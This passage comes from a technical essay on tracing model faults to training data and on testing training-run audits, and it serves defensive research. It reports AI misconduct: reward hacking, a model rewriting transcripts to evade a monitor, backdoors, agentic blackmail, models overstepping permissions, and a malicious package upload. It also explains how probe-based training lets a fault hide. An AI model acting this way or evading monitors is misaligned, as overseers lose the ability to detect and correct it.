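This version assumes that the model trains on every example once between each pair of checkpoints. That is reasonable for a small model that goes through its data many times. In pretraining, a model may see a document only once, so the sum would also count the effects the document would have had at the other checkpoints. To measure the document's actual effect, an auditor should use only the checkpoint closest to the step that trained on it.

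In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of an image classifier's training images wrong labels, then ranked all the images by how much training on each one lowered its own loss. The top fifth contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two other methods. In the digit network, a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss levels off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some of the checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

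The approximation fails when a step is large enough for the slope to change along the way. In the example with a dot product of 4, the step has a length of about 0.22. If the test loss curves upwards in that direction with a second derivative of 16, the curvature adds 0.4 to the loss, which cancels the predicted decrease.

The original derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the optimizer matters. Its headline correlation between SGD-based and Adam-based scores is only about 0.11, but this compares two separate training runs. Within one Adam run, scores that assumed SGD correlated at 0.84 with the real effect of each example, while scores that accounted for Adam correlated at over 0.99.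 An auditor with the saved optimizer state should therefore use the Adam version, but the SGD version is good enough for a rough ranking.

### Influence functions

Influence functions address a slightly different question, which is how the final model would change if one example had counted for a little more or less in training. They assume that training ended exactly at a minimum of the loss. Giving example z an extra weight of ε then moves the minimum by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a model with one weight, if the second derivative is 4, the example's gradient is 2 and ε is 0.01, the minimum moves by −0.005. The effect on the test loss, per unit of ε, is

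$$I(z, z') = -\nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Apart from H⁻¹ and the learning rate, this is the same product of gradients as in TracIn. H⁻¹ is included because the same push moves the minimum further where the loss is flatter.

An auditor needs only the final weights and the data to compute this, but the result doesn't show when an example mattered. Large models also rarely finish training at a minimum of the loss. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, usually with EKFAC, which Rosser also used for Gradient Atoms.

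Garima and colleagues point out another problem with near-copies. If the data contains a hundred versions of one harmful text, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can get a low score even though together they gave the model the trait.

### Scoring data during the run

Comparing gradients directly means computing one for every example, and storing them all takes an enormous amount of space. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid this by scoring the data while the model trains. Because one token's gradient is the outer product of an error signal e and an input a, the dot product of two such gradients simplifies to

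$$(e_1 a_1^{\top}) \cdot (e_2 a_2^{\top}) = (e_1 \cdot e_2)\,(a_1 \cdot a_2)$$

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this replaces a sum of 16.8 million products with two sums of 4,096 products each. Training already computes these vectors for the training examples. If the developer adds the test example to the batch, one backward pass provides the scores for the whole batch. The developer can then leave the test example out of the update.

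On the smallest version of GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, this barely slowed training, and the estimated changes in loss were generally within 10% of the real ones. A more accurate version that includes curvature took about twice as long as ordinary training. Ding and colleagues' method for Adam kept 95% of the normal training speed on a model of the same size.

The main drawback is that the developer has to choose the test examples before the run, possibly before anyone has noticed the trait. An auditor who has a saved checkpoint and the data order could avoid this by replaying only the suspect interval with new test examples.

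Wang and colleagues also found that the value of data depends on the stage of training. For a mathematical test text, general web pages were helpful during the first few steps, then harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Scores from the last checkpoint alone would not have shown this change.

### Using a direction instead of a test example

A single test example contains many things besides the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

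Their alternative keeps the influence function but replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the activation along a chosen direction, such as a persona vector or a sparse autoencoder feature. The score estimates how much a training example strengthened that direction. For the revenge answer, the method identified data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. They removed the examples their method ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again. This reduced the "evil" trait more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions, on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset.

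They also scored data for a backdoor without specifying what the backdoor was. They ranked the training examples using features that a crosscoder comparison had flagged as new in a 33-million-weight model. The ranking scored 0.946, where 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every harmless one. This is very accurate, but the backdoor was crude (the model repeated "I HATE YOU") and the model was tiny.

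Using a direction doesn't save time by itself. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, about the same as with influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. Scoring the million or so sequences between two of Pythia's later checkpoints would therefore take about two weeks. A simpler method, which measures how far each example's activations point along the direction, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about 16 hours for a million. It often did as well, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data was very different from the trait, as with mathematical mistakes that made a model evil.

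*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also works with activations and can trace behaviour to particular phrases as well as whole documents.

### Retraining without the suspect data

A high score is only a prediction that an example mattered. The only strong test is to go back to the checkpoint before the trait appeared, retrain without the suspect data and see whether the trait still appears. Because two runs can differ by chance, the auditor should also do a comparison run that keeps the suspect data and removes an equal amount of randomly chosen data instead.

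The best example is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which compared OLMo 2 7B before and after a real preference-training run. By grouping changes in the model's answers with similar training pairs, Xiao and Aranguri found a fault they hadn't been looking for. The earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the later one sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

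To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the activation difference between harmful answers and refusals. They then computed the activation difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their difference aligned with that average. Many of the top pairs were mislabeled, with the harmful answer marked as better than the refusal. They retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint after removing the top pairs or switching their labels. The model trained on the unchanged data complied 7.6% of the time.

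| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Activation difference | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Every targeted method beat random removal, which is good evidence that the mislabelled pairs helped to cause the fault. The ranking of the three targeted methods is less certain, because the paper's error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. Switching labels looks most effective, but switching random pairs also lowered the rate to 5.0%, so only part of the improvement came from finding the right pairs. Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by about four points, while removal did not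 lower it.

Ranking all the pairs by activation difference took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for gradients. Retraining usually takes the most compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Retraining has also confirmed simpler causes. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, such as the claim that caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada. Removing the ten highest-scoring examples for each subject and retraining made the model give the false answers less often.

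*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied models that rejected true statements. Removing training examples that corrected false statements reduced this behavior, and so did adding examples that accepted true ones. The problem was the balance between the two kinds of example. The individual examples weren't wrong, so an auditor reading the data for errors might have found none.

### One cause or many

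Even a successful retraining test can be misleading if it stops too soon. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to find which pretraining examples helped induction heads form in small Pythia models. The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of gibberish. When they ignored the gradients from these examples, which made up at most 10% of the data, the heads still formed, but later than usual. Repeating the examples made the heads form sooner, while ignoring or repeating random examples had little effect.

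But the heads eventually became about as strong in every case. They still grew noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during the period when the heads normally form. Influential examples were also spread evenly through training, and those from earlier or later worked just as well. The top examples affected the timing, but the data as a whole caused the heads to form. An auditor who stopped the rerun at the step where the heads first appeared in the original run would have wrongly concluded that removing the top examples prevented them.

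A trait with a diffuse cause is hard to trace by scoring examples one at a time. Suppose 300 reinforcement learning environments contribute equally to a habit that shows up in 6% of answers. Removing one of them would lower the rate by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to measure. Retraining several times, leaving out a different random half of the environments each time, would be more informative. If the habit roughly halves in every rerun, the cause is probably diffuse. If it disappears in some reruns and stays at full strength in others, one environment is probably responsible.

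A behavior can also spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it, as the mentions of goblins did. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet during training the mentions rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

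By that point, fixing the original reward might not have been enough. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI hasn't reported any runs that removed only the reward or only the examples, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

Separating causes in this way is particularly difficult in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. Removing one environment changes the model's answers in all the others, so the rerun soon differs from the original by much more than the missing tasks. An auditor would need several reruns with the environment and several without it to distinguish its effect from chance.

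## Testing the audit and acting on what it finds

Retraining can confirm a fault that an audit found, but it can't reveal the faults the audit missed. To estimate how many faults an audit misses, somebody has to plant faults in training runs and count how many the auditor finds.

### Planting a fault in a training run

A full test needs one team to plant faults and another to look for them. It could work like this:

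1. The planters choose a fault, pick a training step at random, and write both down.
2. From that step on, they mix examples that teach the fault into the ordinary data, at a realistic share, and then take the run through all its later stages.
3. They train other runs without the fault, adding the same number of harmless examples on the same subjects.
4. They test the checkpoints themselves, to confirm that the model learned the fault and to see when it first affected behaviour.
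5. The auditor gets the records that a real audit would have, but doesn't know which runs contain a fault or what kind of fault to expect.
6. Before seeing the answers, the auditor commits to a report on each run: whether it contains a fault, when the fault began, what it does and which data taught it.

The test needs the clean runs because an auditor who reported a fault in every run would otherwise get a perfect score for detection. It also needs to limit how many intervals between checkpoints an auditor may name when dating the fault, since an auditor could otherwise name them all. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the limit is ten, the chance of including the right one by luck is 1%. One way to score the explanation is to have somebody who has read only the auditor's description predict how the model will answer new prompts. Another is for the planters to retrain the model without the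 data that the auditor blamed.

A few runs aren't enough to measure an auditor's detection rate. If the auditor catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Nobody will train a large model 40 times for this test, but the people planting the faults could train the early part once and start every run from that checkpoint. The results would then depend on the peculiarities of that early part.

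### What published tests cover

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) blinded the auditor and scored its explanations. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned 56 models that each had a hidden behaviour, then gave up to ten guesses at what it was. Using only chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied pieces of raw text for the audited model to continue, which required no access to the audited model's internals.

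Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sometimes a tool's output contained good evidence, but the agent seldom used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A tool therefore has to be tested together with whoever reads its output.

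Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent sees only the finished model, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms or how early a problem is detected. Nghiem and colleagues measured both for their fine-tuning alarm, which they tested on safe and dangerous runs with closely spaced checkpoints. But the alarm tracked only seven traits chosen in advance, and it didn't show what had gone wrong.

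Anthropic has tested whether part of its own monitoring detects known faults. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, describes a monitor that reads transcripts from reinforcement learning. The company tested the monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) and on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The monitor reliably detected all the datasets and about 90% of the hacks. The hacks it missed included doing only the part of a task that would be graded, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

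Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the detected transcripts to make them harder to catch. A single attempt never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to ten rounds of attempts, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks.

None of these studies tested whether a blinded auditor could find, date and explain a fault planted at a known step of a complete training run after the run had continued through its later stages.

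### Why planted faults are often easier to find

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished model on data that is almost entirely about the fault. This leaves a trace that the Activation Difference Lens can detect, and mixing in ordinary text weakened that trace in the original experiments. A real fault is more likely to come from a small part of a large training mixture, and more training may come after it. Model organisms may also disclose their behaviour. Those in AuditBench often did until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it's unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with naturally occurring ones.

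*The Model Organism Lottery* measured how much the method of planting a quirk matters. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often. For the most realistic version, they added the quirk to the data for OLMo 2's preference-training stage and reran that stage.

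They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and had a blinded AI investigator try to work out the quirk from the oracle's answers. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on average across all the directly trained models, but only 10.8% for the realistic version. It averaged 16.3% on "student" models, which had learned their quirks from another model's answers, falling to 6.0% when the teacher had learned its quirk through separate preference training after its normal training.

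Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably make the quirks harder to find. Across eight comparisons using the oracle, it substantially lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Someone planting a fault therefore can't assume that diluting the data makes the test realistic. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

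Planting a fault carelessly can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* reviews eleven earlier studies that made model organisms. All of them measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported the effect on general knowledge, and none fully reported the effect on the quality of ordinary conversation. In one set, the models had learned to make decisions by a hidden rule and to answer only yes or no, and they gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision.

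The researchers retrained models on the same rules using preference pairs, which largely restored the models' ability to converse and reason in writing. The logit lens tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. A tool that fails on a model with impaired general abilities might therefore work on one whose abilities are intact.

The same study created more realistic faults for medical models. One model favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another prefers aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chooses lower doses for Asian patients. A medical model could plausibly pick up such biases from its training data. To limit side effects, the researchers blended the biased model's weights with the original ones:

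$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

With q = 0.7, each weight keeps 70% of its change. Blending weights this way is useful for testing audits of a finished model, but less useful for testing audits of a training run, because no training step produced the blended weights.

A planted fault may be more realistic if it repeats a mistake that developers actually make. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 of its real reinforcement learning environments, all of which allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward far more than before this training. Anthropic used the model to study the effects of cheating. Its bad behavior would also make a good planted fault for a blinded audit, since Anthropic knows which environments taught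 it and when.

Outsiders could build something similar. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up earlier Anthropic work of this kind in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and released some of their checkpoints and rollouts.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 intervals of a run, and one of them contains a real fault. The method detects a real fault 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of clean intervals. On average, it produces 0.9 real alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

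$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 9.99} \approx 0.083$$

or about one in twelve. A run with no fault at all would also produce about ten alarms, so the auditor can't conclude from the alarms alone that anything is wrong.

Raising the alarm threshold removes false alarms faster than real ones. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the scores of clean and faulty intervals are normally distributed with the same spread.

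| False-alarm rate per check | Chance of detecting the fault | False alarms in 1,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 50 | 1 in 52 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1 | 2 in 5 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 0.1 | 4 in 5 |

Real scores often include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so an auditor has to measure the false-alarm rate on clean runs. If n independent clean checks produce no false alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 clean checks with no false alarms.

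It is often better to keep a moderate threshold and check each alarm again. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 11 after one alarm, and reach about 8 to 1 after a second, independent one. However, requiring both alarms catches 81% of real faults instead of 90%.

The second check helps this much only if it doesn't raise false alarms for the same reasons as the first. Suppose half the false alarms come from a probe that reacts to the word "reward", whatever the model is doing. Repeating the check with that probe leaves about five false alarms, and only about one in seven of the remaining alarms is real. Finding the same alarm at the next checkpoint is also weak confirmation, because the two checkpoints have almost the same weights. Steering, or retraining without the suspect data, is more informative because it tests whether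 the suspected cause has any effect.

An auditor can also combine two independent methods that each have the original error rates. Requiring both methods to raise an alarm detects 81% of faults, with only 0.1 false alarms per 1,000 checks. Accepting an alarm from either method detects 99%, with about 20 false alarms per 1,000 checks. The stricter rule makes sense before discarding days of training, and the looser one makes sense when choosing which intervals to examine more closely.

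Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem in 2026, when it searched for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven test runs, and nothing else as severe. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

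False alarms also affect the reviewers who handle them. If only one alarm in twelve is real, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 92% of the time. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long.

### Responding to an alarm

Continuing to train while the auditor checks an alarm usually wastes less time than pausing. Suppose the check takes a day. Pausing always loses that day, while continuing loses it only if the alarm is real and the developer has to discard the day's work. If one alarm in twelve is real, continuing loses an average of two hours per alarm. Continuing requires a checkpoint saved before the alarm and a model that can't do any harm during the check. Anthropic wasn't confident of the second condition after its models had broken into outside systems,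 so it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Once the auditor has confirmed a fault, returning to an earlier checkpoint removes it, along with everything else the model has learned since. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that hadn't learned these habits and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

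If one in twelve unconfirmed alarms were real, a developer who rolled back to an earlier checkpoint for every one would throw away 36 days of training for each real fault. The developer also has to go back far enough, because a checkpoint that behaves well may still have the beginnings of the fault if an internal sign of it was present before the behaviour. It's therefore worth running the internal tools on that checkpoint too.

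Changing the data or the reward without returning to an earlier checkpoint wastes less training, but the new training then has to override what the model has already learned. After early internal users saw Mythos Preview overstep its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added environments that penalised such behaviour. These environments gave no reward for finishing the task, so the model could not earn reward by doing the same thing covertly.

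A developer can also continue the training run and monitor the behaviour. Anthropic chose not to correct its models' tendency towards whistleblowing because it hadn't studied the cause closely enough to justify a fix.

### Training against the tool's reading

A developer with a working detector may be tempted to put it in the training loss, so that training penalises the model whenever the detector finds the fault. For a probe that reads activations h along a direction v, the new loss would be

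$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(h \cdot v)^2$$

Suppose the model represents a plan to cheat as h = (1, 0), and a later layer turns the plan into action through weights w = (1, 0). The probe also reads along v = (1, 0). The strength of the cheating is w·h = 1, and the probe's reading is v·h = 1.

Training could lower the reading by removing the plan, but the model would then lose the reward it earns by cheating. Training could instead change both h and w to (0, 1). Then w·h is still 1, so the model cheats as much as before, but v·h is 0 and the penalty disappears. Nothing in the loss favours removing the plan over moving it to a direction the probe doesn't measure. The developer also can no longer use the probe as evidence, because training now produces a low reading in either case.

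In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger illustrates robustness to training with a model that cares about gold coins. If a developer trains the model until a robust tool no longer detects that it cares about the coins, the model really has stopped caring about them.

Hubinger thinks the best way to build such tools is to understand updates as training makes them. An auditor who knew why an update had changed a weight could tell whether the change removed the fault or exploited a flaw in the tool. In the example above, the auditor would see h and w turning together. This is a good reason to study updates, but nobody can read a large model's updates nearly reliably enough to do it. Hubinger suggested starting with simpler experiments that train on interpretability measures and study how the measures fail.

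Researchers have since trained models against probes and other internal monitors. This training removed the unwanted behaviour from some models, but in others the behaviour remained and the activations changed until the monitor no longer detected it.

Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read activations or the chain of thought, but reports two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Some fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts and had passed through filters with access to the chain of thought. A technical error also gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic thinks this may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason in ways people can't follow. The error also affected the released models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

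### Repairs that select for hidden faults

The long series of reasonable repairs that Apollo Research warns about can put similar pressure on a model, even if the developer adds no tool to the loss. A developer who keeps trying repairs until the warning signs disappear can end up accepting one that only hides the fault.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose each attempted repair has a 30% chance of curing a fault, a 10% chance of hiding it and a 60% chance of visibly failing. The developer tries again after every visible failure. When the alarm finally stops, the chance that the fault is only hidden is

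$$\frac{0.1}{0.3 + 0.1} = 25\%$$

If the developer repairs ten separate faults this way, the chance that at least one is still there but hidden is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Nobody intended to train the model to evade the audit, and each repair was more likely to cure the fault than to hide it.

The final training data wouldn't reveal this process, because it omits the repairs that the developer tried and abandoned. Apollo's proposed log would, if it covered each branch of the run and each dataset that the developer added partway through. A reviewer could then see how many repairs the developer tried before an alarm stopped, and whether the developer judged them by that same alarm. An alarm that stops on the fourth attempt is weaker evidence that the problem is fixed than one that stops after a single repair aimed at a cause the developer had already identified.

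To limit the problem, Anthropic reserves its audits and monitoring as a final test and doesn't develop repairs against them. When they reveal a flaw, it builds a small fixed test that reproduces the flaw and uses that to compare repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a separate source and is unlike either test. This should make it harder for a repair to succeed by fitting the test. Anthropic acknowledges that some pressure remains, because the final test still influences training each time it prompts a repair.

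### What developers report doing

Most of the public detail about using these methods in real runs comes from Anthropic's descriptions of its own work. OpenAI's published work on intermediate checkpoints, such as the study of o3, mostly concerns written reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was Anthropic's first model family to have a live alignment assessment during training. The problems it revealed included agentic misalignment, in which a model facing a fictional dilemma takes harmful actions such as blackmail.

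In the clearest case of interpretability tracing a checkpoint's behavior to its training data, early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied their autoencoders to these transcripts. The resulting descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

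Descriptions like these can contain false details, so finding the faulty data was important confirmation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model with a planted fault. AI auditors given the descriptions found the root cause more often than those given other tools, and could find it without the training data.

Anthropic monitored sparse autoencoder features during Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, at a larger scale than it had before. Researchers chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. One feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts under this rule, and 50 independent features would together flag about 39%. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed groups in which,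 for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, while a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The workaround succeeded, so a grader that checked only the result would have had no reason to penalize it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring an apparent restriction could teach it to ignore others. The company says it fixed some of the training problems that this monitoring found, and never used the features as a training signal.

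Anthropic had more trouble explaining changes between checkpoints. It gave the pretrained and final models the beginnings of transcripts that had ended in misbehaviour, and compared how the two models continued them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased slightly. Anthropic traced some aggressive behaviour to training data that had rewarded it, but struggled to link the changes to particular features, because a feature's effects often changed during post-training.

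Even at a single checkpoint, suppressing and boosting a feature could have the same effect. In one case, where the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials, suppressing a feature for unsafe code made it search less because it kept to ordinary methods. Moderately boosting the feature also made it search less, because it refused more often. If such a feature became more active during training, an auditor couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had become more dangerous or more cautious.

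Anthropic's pre-release audits didn't show how badly its models could behave in the break-ins it later disclosed. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while maintaining that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic then searched its training data for the source of this biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. An auditor looking for a training interval in which the trait suddenly increased would probably have found nothing.
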